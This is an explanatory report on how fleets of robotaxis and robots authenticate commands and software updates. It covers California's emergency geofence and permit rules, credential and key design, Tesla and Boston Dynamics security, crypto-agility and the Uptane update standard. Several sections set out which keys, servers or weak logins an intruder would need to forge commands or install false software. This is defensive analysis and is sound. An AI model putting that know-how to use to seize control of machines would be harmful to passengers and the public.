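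The best time for a proper identity check is at sign-up. During those 30 business days, a company could give each department its own login, so that the slow work of confirming identity is done before an emergency starts. The statute allows this but doesn't require it. The DMV could require it without slowing anyone down at the scene.

How much proof an operator demands before obeying an order should depend on the harm a false order could do. A false geofence would lose the company some fares and leave some passengers looking for another ride, but a delay in obeying a real one could block an ambulance, so it is reasonable to act first and check afterwards. Waymo's staff can unlock a car's doors remotely for first responders, and they should check such a request firmly before acting on it, because a caller who isn't an officer could use it to reach the passenger.

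### Hand signals

An officer directing traffic at an intersection has no credential except a uniform, a vehicle with flashing lights, and the way other drivers respond. Robotaxis must recognize these cues too, and they have done so badly. San Francisco's deputy police chief, Nicole Jones, told PERF that a Waymo car had stopped for a motorcycle officer and then driven around the officer into a motorcade. Austin police reported that robotaxis responded inconsistently to officers directing traffic, especially those on horseback.

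On November 20, 2026, Waymo issued a recall over the problem and its cars' handling of closed freeway lanes. The remedy is a software update, so the cars stay in service. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the fix raises a new question of what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

Human drivers judge from context whether someone signalling to them has authority, and they sometimes get it wrong. A sensible rule for a robotaxi is to stop for almost anyone who signals it to, since stopping is usually safe, but to require much stronger evidence of authority before following a signal to go against a red light. People can still exploit this readiness to stop, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 when they immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

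An officer's hand signal also reaches fewer cars than a geofence does, only those in view. But every car uses the same software to interpret hand signals, so a misreading at one intersection is likely to recur at others.

### The permit

The DMV's strongest power over a fleet is its control of the permit. Until 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. In August 2023, after robotaxis from Cruise had blocked emergency responders, the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits after claims that it had misrepresented the crash. Cruise never got them back, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

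The April regulations added intermediate steps. The California DMV can cut the size of a fleet, limit its area or hours, bar it from certain roads or weather, or require a person in the car. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose a restriction immediately. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines such a hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue during an investigation.

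On November 11, 2026, the DMV used this power to bar Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 while officers were slowing traffic. The DMV noted that the Burlingame incident came after earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May, and its June recall also concerned construction zones.

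Waymo responded, correctly, that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV's case is about the chance of a severe injury to people working on a freeway. Repeated failures after a fix are a fair reason to doubt the next one. To resume freeway service, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Meanwhile, it can carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

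California's order applied only within the state. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, to evaluate its performance, although no regulator had ordered it to. The restriction was reported on November 17, but Hogan dates it to November 18. The DMV had to gather evidence, make a legal finding and issue a notice to change the fleet's behavior in one state, while Waymo could change it everywhere by its own decision.

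Federal authority may also limit state power over these vehicles. The law blog Inside Global Tech argues that some of California's requirements, such as the voice link, may encroach on vehicle design, which the federal government regulates. A court could therefore strike down some of these requirements. Restrictions on where a company may operate seem less vulnerable to that objection because they don't regulate the vehicle's design.

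### Germany and Britain

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Every such vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must contact the passengers if the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition. The law also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor sets and refuse one that would endanger people. Waymo describes this kind of check as part of its own design.

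The Act requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the radio link to its supervisor fails or someone gains unauthorised access to the link. Like California's certification, this duty protects the link from company to car, but it wouldn't catch a false request that the supervisor believed. The Act has no equivalent to the two-minute geofence. Under Germany's road traffic regulations, however, a police officer's directions, including hand signals, override all other traffic rules.

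Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two bodies. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the maker, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. When nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee the journey. Regulators can issue compliance notices, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

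British cities have more power than Californian ones before a robotaxi service begins. A service that resembles a taxi or private hire service needs the local licensing authority's consent to get a permit, and the government must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities likely to be affected. A city that can withhold consent can negotiate geofences for parades and road closures in advance. It could also block a safe service for poor reasons, such as protecting local taxi drivers.

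### Should officials get direct control?

Officials have a strong case for faster control. Live in the Future reports that an Austin officer on the way to a mass shooting spent several minutes moving a Waymo car out of an ambulance's path. It also quotes a July letter in which the head of NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit what police officials told PERF. Those officials complained mostly about the time it takes to deal with a car with nobody in it, and didn't think self-driving cars endangered the public more than human drivers do.

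Giving police their own credentials would save some of that time, but many people would then hold them. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies. If even a fraction of them had logins that could move cars, some would lose their logins and a few might misuse them. An official could also order cars away from a place for reasons unrelated to an emergency. Section 38751 sets no maximum size for a geofence and requires no later review of the orders.

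California's choice to route orders through the company seems right for now, because the company can limit what each request does and a person there may notice that something is odd. This protection is weaker for geofence orders, where the two-minute deadline discourages questions. Public logs of each order, with the agency and the stated reason, would help expose misuse without slowing the response.

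Pressure for a simpler system will grow as more companies enter each city. Jones told PERF that her officers would not remember 50 training videos from 50 companies, and Commander Craig Valenzuela of the Los Angeles police wants one set of standards and one call centre. Common standards would help everyone, but a single call centre is riskier because one false order that got past its staff could reach every company's cars. Today, someone would have to fool each company separately.

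## How does a robot check that a command is genuine?

A robot can check only the credential that comes with a command. The reliability of that check depends on how many copies of the key exist, who holds them, and whether anyone can replace a stolen key. These conditions change over a robot's working life, which may include several owners and long periods without a network connection.

### The life of a credential

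A factory can generate a robot's key on a factory computer and copy it into the robot, or it can have the robot generate the key itself. The second way is safer because the factory never has a copy that somebody could steal. Each of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots generates its own storage encryption keys during manufacture and the company keeps no copy, according to its *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), a paper for customers' IT departments. Uptane, an open standard for updating software in vehicles, recommends a separate key for each of the small computers in a car. If those are key pairs, the carmaker's database needs only the public keys.

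The robot then has to store its key where a thief can't simply copy it. Spot has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that encrypts the robot's storage key, which protects the data on its drive, with a second key held only in the chip. At start-up, the chip releases the storage key only if the robot's firmware and security settings still match their original state. Someone who moves the drive to another computer therefore finds only encrypted data. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) describes the same kind of protection for Stretch, the company's warehouse robot.

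Boston Dynamics designed Spot to withstand brief physical access, but concedes that somebody with unlimited time and a stolen robot might find a new way to reach the data inside. The same is probably true of any robot that works unattended, so fleet designers should assume that somebody will eventually extract a key.

Enrolment ties a machine to its owner and to the people and programs the owner trusts. When a Tesla owner adds an outside application, the Tesla phone app shows the developer's registered web domain and asks the owner to approve it. This works only if the car is online and paired with the phone. The car then lists the domain beside the new key on its Locks screen, so the owner can later see who has access (Tesla, 2024). *Package vehicle*, Tesla's reference for programmers, describes a second route that works over Bluetooth next to the car. The owner taps a key card on the centre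 console and confirms the request on the car's screen. Both routes require something a remote intruder does not have, either the owner's paired phone or a key card.

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly. Spot's add-on computers, for example, receive a token that lasts 12 hours, and then have to refresh it or log in again. Tesla applications use a long-lived "refresh token" to obtain working tokens, and since February 2024 each new refresh token has cancelled the user's previous one.

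Expiry dates only work if the machine knows the time. Uptane warns that a vehicle computer with a slow clock may accept expired instructions, while one with a fast clock may reject valid ones. For machines without a trustworthy clock, it recommends a server that sends the current time in a signed message. A robot that has spent months in storage with a flat battery could have the same problem.

Withdrawing a credential is harder than issuing one, because every machine that would otherwise accept it has to be told. Some vehicle computers are so limited that they can check only one signature, and Uptane acknowledges that these have "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". Tesla's system handles the ordinary case well. When an owner removes an application's key, the car stops obeying the application, which finds out afterwards when it checks the car's status or its commands fail.

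A robot should keep its factory identity when it is resold, but everything the seller added should be removed. The networking standard IEEE 802.1AR allows for this by separating a permanent identity, which the maker installs, from local identities that each owner adds. On a Tesla, a key with the owner role can add or remove other keys, so the handover isn't complete until the seller's owner key is off the car's list. Someone who buys a used Spot would likewise want new accounts and a new Wi-Fi password. It would be easy to skip these changes when selling several hundred used robots, because the robots still work with the old accounts on them.

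### Three designs for a fleet of 10,000

In the simplest design, every robot in the fleet stores the same key and obeys any command that carries a valid authentication tag made with that key. A thief who extracts the key from one robot can forge commands to all of them.

The company then has to put a new key in every robot. If 3% of them are offline that day, 300 keep the old one and will keep accepting the thief's commands until the company reaches them. The company can let its server accept the old key until they are updated, or it can cut them off and send technicians. If half of the missing robots reconnect each week, about 19 still have the old key after four weeks. The company also has to protect the new key in a way that doesn't depend on the old one, or the thief can read it on its way to the robots.

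The second design gives each robot its own device key. Reading out one key then exposes only one robot, and the company can block that key without touching the other 9,999. But if each key is a secret shared between the robot and the fleet server, the server side holds 10,000 secrets. Uptane says this trades security for speed, because shared keys are quicker to use but a break-in at the key server could mean replacing the keys in every vehicle. It suggests keeping them on an isolated machine that only checks vehicles' reports and encrypts software for particular computers. Key pairs avoid the problem because a stolen list of public keys is useless for forgery.

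Key pairs don't protect the fleet if an intruder takes over a server that is authorized to command every robot. The intruder doesn't need to steal any robot's key, because the robots accept the server's commands as genuine, so all 10,000 are exposed again. A researcher reported a weakness of this sort to Tesla in 2017.

In the third design, the fleet server carries commands but can't create them. Somebody else, such as the customer who owns the robots, holds the private signing key, and each robot stores the matching public key. An intruder on the server can still block or delay commands and read status reports, but would need the signing key to forge a command. If one key covers a fleet of 10,000 robots, a thief who steals it can command all of them, whereas if 50 customers each hold a separate key for their own 200 robots, one stolen key gives control of only 200.

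| Design | Thief reads the key out of one robot | Intruder takes over the fleet server | Main work of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 10,000 robots exposed | 10,000 exposed | New key in every robot; 300 offline robots keep the old one |
| Device key per robot, server may command all | 1 exposed | 10,000 exposed | Block one key, or remove the intruder and replace the server's credentials |
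| Separate signing key | 1 exposed | None exposed to forged orders, but the intruder can block genuine ones | Replace the signing key if somebody steals it |

The third design is awkward for a busy fleet, although it looks best in the table. Waymo averages about 2,400 rides an hour, too many for a person to sign an order for each one. A computer would have to sign them automatically, and anyone who took over that computer would have much the same power as an intruder on the fleet server.

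A mixture of server-issued and separately signed orders probably suits most large fleets. The server can issue routine orders, which the robots check against their own safety limits. Rare, far-reaching orders, such as disabling the whole fleet or changing the list of accepted keys, can require a signing key that the server doesn't hold. Requiring two or three key holders to approve those orders would reduce the risk further.

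### Tesla's signed commands

Tesla uses the third design for commands from outside applications to customers' cars. A token gets a message past Tesla's server, but the car acts only on commands signed with a key on its own list. The application's developer keeps the private key and normally runs a small program, supplied by Tesla, that signs each command before passing it to Tesla.

Before sending commands, the application carries out a handshake with the car. The handshake fails if the car doesn't recognise the application's key. Commands then carry counters, so a recorded message doesn't work a second time. Since May 2025, owners have been able to see in the phone app how outside applications use their cars.

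The signatures still require trust in Tesla, because Tesla writes both the phone app that enrols new keys and the car software that checks them, and a software update could change either one.

Several cars and functions fall outside the system:

- **Older cars.** Model S and Model X cars from before 2021 don't support the signed protocol.
- **Most business vehicles.** Tesla introduced the signing requirement between November 2023 and January 2024 but excluded fleet accounts "until further notice", according to Tesla's *Announcements and Changelog*. The current command list, Tesla's *Vehicle Commands*, still states that most business vehicles don't need the signing program.
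- **Waking a car.** This request goes to Tesla's servers without a signature, according to TeslaSync's *Remote vehicle commands*, the guide to an independent project that connects to Tesla cars.
- **Reading data.** An application can request a car's data with a token alone. Some older cars can also stream data without an enrolled key, once somebody turns on a setting in the car.

The exemption for business vehicles matters most because businesses are the customers most likely to have one account that reaches many cars. An exempt car seems to accept an unsigned command as long as Tesla's server forwards it, which puts it in the second row of the table. A few sensitive functions, such as setting the PIN that a driver must enter, still require the signed protocol. The changelog gives no reason for the exemption. It is likely meant as a convenience for companies with existing software, although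 three years is a long time for a temporary exception.

Tesla wrote these documents for outside developers, and they don't establish how the company authenticates the remote staff who can drive its robotaxis. The same protections may not apply there.

### Spot and other four-legged robots

Makers of four-legged robots differ widely in how they apply methods that have been available for years. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, reviewed 130 publications and compared six commercial robots. Spot did well in the comparison, but Sabouri found serious weaknesses in robots from Unitree, Xiaomi and Ghost Robotics.

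On Spot, the customer creates an account for each user and decides whether that person may only operate the robot or also configure it. After a login, the robot issues a token signed with its own device key, and no other Spot will accept that token. The robot also limits each account to six login attempts a minute to slow password guessing. A user's software can confirm that it is talking to a real Spot by checking a certificate from Boston Dynamics. The company's own software does this, and the company tells outside developers to do the same.

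Boston Dynamics keeps support access to its robots, which it promises to use only with advance notice and the customer's consent. Each credential works on one robot and expires after a short time, and a protected system records which employee received it and for which robot. Customers can block the connection on their own networks without affecting normal operation. This is a stronger safeguard than the company's promise because customers can enforce it themselves.

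| Robot | How it checks the sender of a command | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Spot | Password, then a token valid for one robot | Traffic between the robot and some outside services has no encryption |
| Unitree models | Varies by model | Weak Bluetooth set-up, and credentials that put whole fleets at risk |
| Xiaomi CyberDog | Login | A default login that is public knowledge |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | None on one control channel | Anyone who can reach that channel can send commands |

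Price explains part of the pattern, since Unitree and Xiaomi robots cost far less than Spot, but it doesn't explain the Vision 60, which Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. Sabouri attributes the pattern to owners and makers neglecting routine work. ROS 2, the common robot software, has a security extension that can authenticate every program in a robot, but users often leave it off. Turning it on requires issuing a certificate to each participant, writing permission files, and planning how to replace and withdraw keys, which small laboratories tend to put off indefinitely.

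Regulation probably matters too. In many countries, carmakers have to meet United Nations rules on cybersecurity and software updates, but Sabouri found no equivalent for four-legged robots. A customer who doesn't ask about keys may therefore get a robot whose maker hasn't thought much about them.

Speed is a weaker reason to skip these checks. According to Sabouri, encrypting and checking each message takes one to three milliseconds, which most robots can tolerate. Opening a new secure connection takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, which may be too long for a robot climbing stairs, since Sabouri reports that a 50-millisecond delay can make it miss a step. Resuming an earlier session instead takes under 10 milliseconds. Delays are also less dangerous for a robot that keeps its balance without the operator's help.

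The comparison has weaknesses. Sabouri relied on public documents, so a company that publishes a long security paper has an advantage over one that publishes nothing. The result also depends on which robots researchers chose to examine. Only 15 of the sources ran tests directly on four-legged robots, and most of the rest came from neighbouring fields such as cars and drones.

Sabouri also reports that Spot uses client certificates, which would make each program that connects to the robot prove its identity cryptographically. Boston Dynamics describes certificates for the robot, but passwords and tokens for the people and programs that command it. The company is more likely to be right about its own product, so Spot's login is probably a little more ordinary than the survey suggests. A customer who chooses or stores passwords badly can still weaken it, but Spot remains much more secure than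 robots with a public login or no login.

### Replacing cryptographic methods

Good key management can't protect a robot if someone breaks the mathematics behind its keys. A robot that enters service in 2026 may still be working in the late 2030s, and its cryptographic methods may not stay secure that long.

This concern became more pressing on December 2, 2026, when the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The statement didn't name the affected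 algorithms and wasn't about robots. According to the companies, the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had expected to move to those standards in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

Robot makers can't yet tell from the public statements whether their products have a problem. Spot's tokens, for example, use elliptic-curve signatures, a very common type that a large enough quantum computer could break, but it isn't clear whether the new findings affect them too. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that even NIST's statement named no algorithms. The experts who know the details have apparently promised secrecy. The sensible response is to prepare for the change without waiting for the details.

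Moving once to a newer method may not be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using Claude found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects Spot's storage. Neither result affected a system in use, but a maker that had built HAWK permanently into a robot would have had to start again with another scheme. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) concludes that the ability to change algorithms, which engineers call crypto-agility, is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

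Timing is the hardest part of moving a fleet to a new method of checking commands. A robot normally receives the new method in a software update, which it checks using the old method. The maker therefore has to switch while the old method is still secure. If the old method fails first, the robot can't tell the maker's update from a forgery, and the only safe remedy may be for a technician to update each robot in person.

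Hardware limits can also make post-quantum signatures hard to adopt. The most common type of elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420. A controller that signed 100 commands a second would need about 1.9 megabits a second for the signatures alone, compared with about 0.05 with elliptic-curve signatures. Most systems can avoid this by signing only at the start of a session and authenticating later commands with a faster temporary key. A small motor controller might still not have enough memory for the larger keys and signatures.

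Older machines may have chips that can't be changed. Spot's early Explorer models contain a security chip built to the older TPM 1.2 standard, which relies on two ageing algorithms, RSA and SHA-1. Later models use TPM 2.0, which supports a choice of algorithms. Tesla introduced the more secure signed protocol after selling its older Model S and Model X cars, and years later those cars still work without it.

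Finally, the maker has to switch off the old method, because an intruder who can break it can bypass the new one on any robot that accepts both. In a fleet of 10,000 with 3% offline, 300 robots would miss the change. If the maker left the old method on everywhere until the last of them reconnected, the other 9,700 would stay exposed too. It would do better to switch off the old method on each robot once that robot confirms the new one, and to set a date after which it sends someone to collect the rest.

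## What can a remote software update change, and who can send one?

A maker normally replaces a robot's method of checking commands through the update channel, the network path that delivers new software to machines. Whoever can sign an update can rewrite a robot's checks on every other command, so the ability to sign updates is the strongest form of command over a fleet.

Many safeguards on robot fleets, such as Tesla's speed cap on remote driving and DJI's former no-fly zones, are only software limits, so an update can remove them. Updates are also harder to reverse than other commands. An operator can correct a wrong geofence a minute later over the same connection, but a bad update may break that connection.

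*Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a survey of cars whose functions depend mainly on software, ranks updates as the most critical cybersecurity challenge, because one compromised update could affect millions of vehicles at once. The ranking seems right for robot fleets too, although they are smaller.

### What an update can reach

*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) separates firmware updates, which change the operating system and core software, from application updates, which do not. Drones also receive data over the network, such as maps, settings and missions. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, warns that tampering with either software or data could remove safety features or permanently alter a drone's missions. A false map may lead a drone into a forbidden area even if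 its software works correctly.

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, points out that motors, gearboxes, brakes and batteries wear out in ways that no software update can correct. It also warns that remote maintenance can't replace protection on the machine itself while a hazard is unfolding.

Makers can also design a part so that remote updates cannot change it. An emergency stop that cuts motor power through its own wiring would keep working whatever the new software did. That is a good reason to keep at least one stop device off the update channel, even though makers would then have to fix its faults by hand.

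Several companies usually help send an update. A modern car may contain 70 to 150 small computers, according to *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), and outside suppliers typically write the software for them. The carmaker collects the suppliers' files and distributes them, often through a cloud company and a mobile network. The car's owner may then start the installation. Rivian's customers do this themselves, while Waymo owns its cars and installs the updates itself.

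### Uptane: two lists that must agree

*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos, 2018), which introduces the Uptane standard, describes the trade-off a maker faces when it signs updates with a single key. If the maker keeps the key on equipment with no internet connection, an intruder on the update server won't find it, but a person has to sign every change, and the maker can't easily send different software to different vehicles or withdraw a faulty version at once. If the maker keeps the key online, the server can sign updates automatically, but an intruder on the server can use the key too. Locking the online key inside a security chip doesn't help much, because the intruder can have the chip sign whatever he likes.

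Uptane uses both offline and online keys. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute launched it in January 2017, after working with the makers and suppliers behind 78% of the vehicles on US roads. It requires two repositories, which are servers that hold signed lists. The image repository lists all valid software, and people sign that list with offline keys. The Director repository selects what each vehicle should install next and automatically signs those instructions with online keys. A vehicle installs software only if both repositories list it.

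An update under the current Uptane standard goes roughly as follows:

1. Each small computer in the vehicle signs a report of the software it is running. The vehicle's main computer, called the Primary, bundles these reports and sends them to the Director.
2. The Director looks up the vehicle in a private inventory, checks the reports and works out which new files are compatible with one another. It then signs an instruction that names a file for each computer, identified by something like its serial number.
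3. The Primary checks the signatures, version number and expiry date on the instruction. It rejects an instruction that has expired or is older than the last one.
4. The Primary looks for the same file on the image repository's list. The name, size and hash must match. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file.
5. The Primary downloads the file, checks its hash and passes it on to the computer that needs it. That computer makes its own checks, should save a copy of its working software first, and installs the new file at a safe moment, such as when the vehicle is parked.
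6. The computer signs a new report, so the Director can see at the next check-in whether the installation worked.

In short, computer *c* installs file *f*, with hash *h*, only if all of these hold:

Director's list contains (*c*, *f*, *h*)

Image list contains (*f*, *h*)

Hash(downloaded file) = *h*

New release number ≥ current release number

The release number is optional but important. Without it, somebody could order a vehicle to install old, genuine software with a known security hole.

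Weak computers may check only the Director's signature. Uptane calls this partial verification and recommends it only for computers that can't manage the full check. Kuppusamy and colleagues advise against it for any computer that affects safety. A computer that can't check anything should not receive remote updates.

*zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard but objects to the load on its Director, which must check 100 signatures each time a vehicle with 100 computers checks in. That load matters little for a robotaxi fleet. If 4,000 cars, each with 100 computers, checked in once a day, the Director would verify about five signatures a second.

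The Director doesn't have to belong to the maker. *Secure Over-the-Air Updates* (2017), a presentation by Advanced Telematic Systems, a German company that built an early commercial version, suggested that a fleet manager or dealer could run one. A factory that owns 200 robots could then decide when they update, while the maker decides which software is valid, and neither could install anything alone.

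### What an intruder gains

Each repository splits its signing among four roles. The root role lists the keys that all four roles may use. The targets role describes the software files, the snapshot role records which lists belong together, and the timestamp role shows whether anything is new. A repository can also require threshold approval, where a set number of separate key holders must sign, such as three of five. With three of five, a thief would need three keys, and the maker could lose two without being locked out.

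| What the intruder controls | What the intruder gains |
|---|---|
| The network between server and vehicle | Can block or delay updates, but can't forge them |
| The image repository's server, without the offline keys | Can withhold files, but can't get new software installed |
| The image repository, including its offline keys | Can list false software as valid, but vehicles ignore it unless the Director orders it |
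| The Director, with its online keys | Can withhold updates or order genuine files that don't work together. Can install false software only on computers with partial verification, and only after also taking over the vehicle's Primary |
| Both repositories and their signing keys | Can install any software on every vehicle |
| Enough root keys for one repository | Can name new keys for every role there, which gives lasting control of that repository |
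| Enough root keys for both | Can install any software and may be able to lock the maker out |

The most likely serious case is an intruder in the Director, because that server has to stay online. The intruder could still do considerable damage, since a vehicle with mismatched software may not work. Suppliers can limit the damage by recording in the signed lists which files conflict.

The offline keys are harder to steal, but they can still be stolen or misused by accident. Kuppusamy and colleagues describe a case in which a thief takes a supplier's offline key, signs malicious software and submits it to the maker as an ordinary delivery. If the maker accepts the file, its own staff enter it in both repositories, so comparing the lists reveals nothing wrong. As a defence, they suggest that the maker and the supplier read the hashes aloud on a video call.

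### Recovering from a stolen key

Recovering from a break-in at the Director is fairly easy. The maker rebuilds the server, and the holders of the root keys sign a new list that replaces the online keys. Vehicles get the new list when they next connect, and reject anything the thief signs afterwards with the old keys. If a vehicle can't connect, expiry dates limit the harm, because the thief's instructions eventually lapse.

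Replacing the root keys takes more care. A vehicle accepts a new root list only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones have signed it. It must also go through the lists in order, from version 7 to 8 to 9, so a robot that comes out of storage after three years needs every list it missed.

This leaves two situations with no good remote remedy. If a thief holds enough root keys, vehicles can't distinguish the thief's replacement list from the maker's. If the maker loses too many root keys, it can't sign a replacement list. Either way, technicians would probably have to visit the vehicles.

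In a discussion group for The Update Framework, the general-purpose system on which Uptane builds, one participant proposed that vehicles keep trusting their original root keys as a fallback. The reply, in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, was that makers often replace keys because the old ones turned out to be weak or exposed, so anyone who had broken the old keys could harm the whole fleet if vehicles still trusted them. The reply added that the fallback would leave no secure way to retire keys that quantum computers could break. The objection is sound, but it means that a maker has to look after its root keys for as long as its last robot is in service, and some robot start-ups may not survive that long.

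In 2024 Lorch, Larraz and colleagues reported six new weaknesses in Uptane's design in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. The standards body suggested changes to address them.

Uptane is a standard for road vehicles, though it suggests that drones could use it too. Some robots lack much more basic protection. NIST (2026) lists a weakness, CVE-2026-1442, in how Unitree protects its firmware files, which could let an outsider alter an update that a robot would then trust. The record covers all of Unitree's products as of February 26, 2026, and still named no fix in August. It reports no publicly documented way to put such an update on a robot without the owner's knowledge.

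### Staged release

Uptane can't protect a fleet from a faulty update that the robots' maker approves, because the update will have valid signatures and appear on both lists. The standard also doesn't cover malicious code that somebody inserts into the software before signing.

The usual protection against faulty updates is to release each update in stages. If a maker with 100,000 machines sends a faulty update to 1% of them first and stops there, the fault reaches 1,000 machines instead of all 100,000.

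In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for governing autonomous systems, an update typically goes to a small test group, then a larger one, then the full fleet. It moves to the next stage only on the basis of measured results. The rollout can't start without a valid signature, the required test results and a version number that fits the fleet's approved upgrade path.

A small group catches common faults better than rare ones. If a fault affects one machine in 2,000, the chance that it affects none of the first 1,000 is

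(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

The maker would see nothing wrong 61% of the time, and a full release would then break about 50 machines. A second stage of 10,000 machines would probably produce about five failures, and would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. The choice of which machines to update first also matters, because a test group of robotaxis in Phoenix would reveal little about how the update performs in snow.

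Differences in software across a fleet make testing even harder. Some machines miss updates, and owners decline others, so ten optional updates could in theory leave 1,024 different combinations in use. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* proposes saving testing time by recording how close each earlier test came to breaking a safety requirement, then rerunning the closest ones first after an update. This should work well when an update changes little, but how close the old software came to failing is a poor guide to entirely new problems.

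When an update closes a security hole, staging the release leaves the last machines to receive it exposed the longest. A maker might reasonably cut a week-long schedule to a day if somebody is already exploiting the hole. Skipping the first stage would save only a few more hours, which is seldom worth the risk.

### Health checks and automatic return

After an update, a machine should test itself before it goes back to work. It can check that it starts, that its sensors respond, that its brakes or joints work and that it can still reach the fleet server. The maker should also compare the updated machines with the rest, since a small rise in sudden stops or requests for remote help may be noticeable only across hundreds of machines.

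If the self-test fails, the machine should return to its previous software without waiting for an order, so it needs to keep a copy of that software. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) recommended that each computer have enough storage for both its working software and the new download, so that a corrupted file never overwrites the only good copy. Storing only the parts that have changed takes less space, but some very small computers don't have room for even that.

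Letting a robot automatically return to its previous software conflicts somewhat with the rule against installing old versions, which stops an intruder from bringing back a security hole. A good compromise is for the robot to keep its old copy until the new one passes its checks, then refuse anything older than the new version. If a fault appears later, the maker can resend the old software under a new release number.

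A robot also needs enough power and a safe position during an update. A drone that runs out of battery halfway through the installation may not start again, and a humanoid robot should sit down before its controller restarts.

### Rivian, November 2023

A software update can leave a machine unusable, which engineers call bricking. Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks, came close to this on November 13, 2023, when it sent out update 2023.42. Owners who installed it found blank screens and frozen progress bars, but the fault was in the infotainment system, not the parts that drive the truck. In a statement quoted by InsideEVs, Rivian blamed "a fat finger" and said it had sent out the wrong version of the software, with the wrong security certificates.

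Rivian cancelled the update within two hours. By then 1,463 vehicles had installed it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024). Rivian put this at about 3% of its vehicles, which implies a fleet of around 49,000. The blank screens were also a safety problem, because drivers could lose the windshield defroster controls. Rivian knew of no crashes or injuries.

Rivian first expected to have to repair the trucks in person, but 404 Media later corrected its headline to report that this proved unnecessary. Rivian sent a new update on November 15, and all 1,463 vehicles had it by November 19. The trucks had evidently kept enough working software to receive it.

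Rivian was also lucky that its customers choose when to install updates. Only the eager ones did so within those two hours, which created an accidental staged release. A company that owns its fleet and installs updates automatically has no staged release unless it builds one.

### Jeep, October 2025

The Jeep case was more dangerous because the fault appeared on the road. On October 10, 2025, Jeep sent an update to its plug-in hybrid Wrangler 4xe. Owners reported error messages, sudden loss of power while driving and vehicles that had to be towed, according to the Cars.com article *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

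NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) traces the fault to the update, which changed the software of the telematics box, the part that handles the car's wireless connection. The box then failed to communicate completely with the processor that controls the hybrid engine, and the processor could restart while the car was moving. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. By October 15, Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, knew of no crashes or injuries.

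An update to a part that sounds harmless could therefore stop the engine, so an update's label is a poor guide to the testing it needs. The car started and drove normally at first, so a simple check after installation might have passed. A useful check would have had to include some driving.

Chrysler received its first reports on October 10. Its safety office opened an investigation on October 14, the day NHTSA called about over 200 complaints, and decided on a recall two days later. Chrysler made a temporary repair by changing a setting on its own servers. According to The Drive, returning to the previous software also fixed the fault, and did no harm because the update hadn't fixed anything critical. Chrysler was still working on a final repair when it filed the recall on October 17.

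Neither company mentions a staged release in its filing. That approach might not have been enough for Jeep if it had relied on complaints. NHTSA's 200 complaints came from a fleet of 24,238 vehicles, so a 1% test group of about 240 might have produced two complaints in the same four days. Automatic reports of processor restarts would have been a much stronger signal.

### Waymo, June 2026

A remote update channel can spread a fault, but it can also repair a fleet quickly. In 2015 Chrysler had to recall 1.4 million vehicles to close a security hole, and it mailed each owner a USB drive with the new software. Waymo's June 2026 recall did not involve owners, dealers or the mail.

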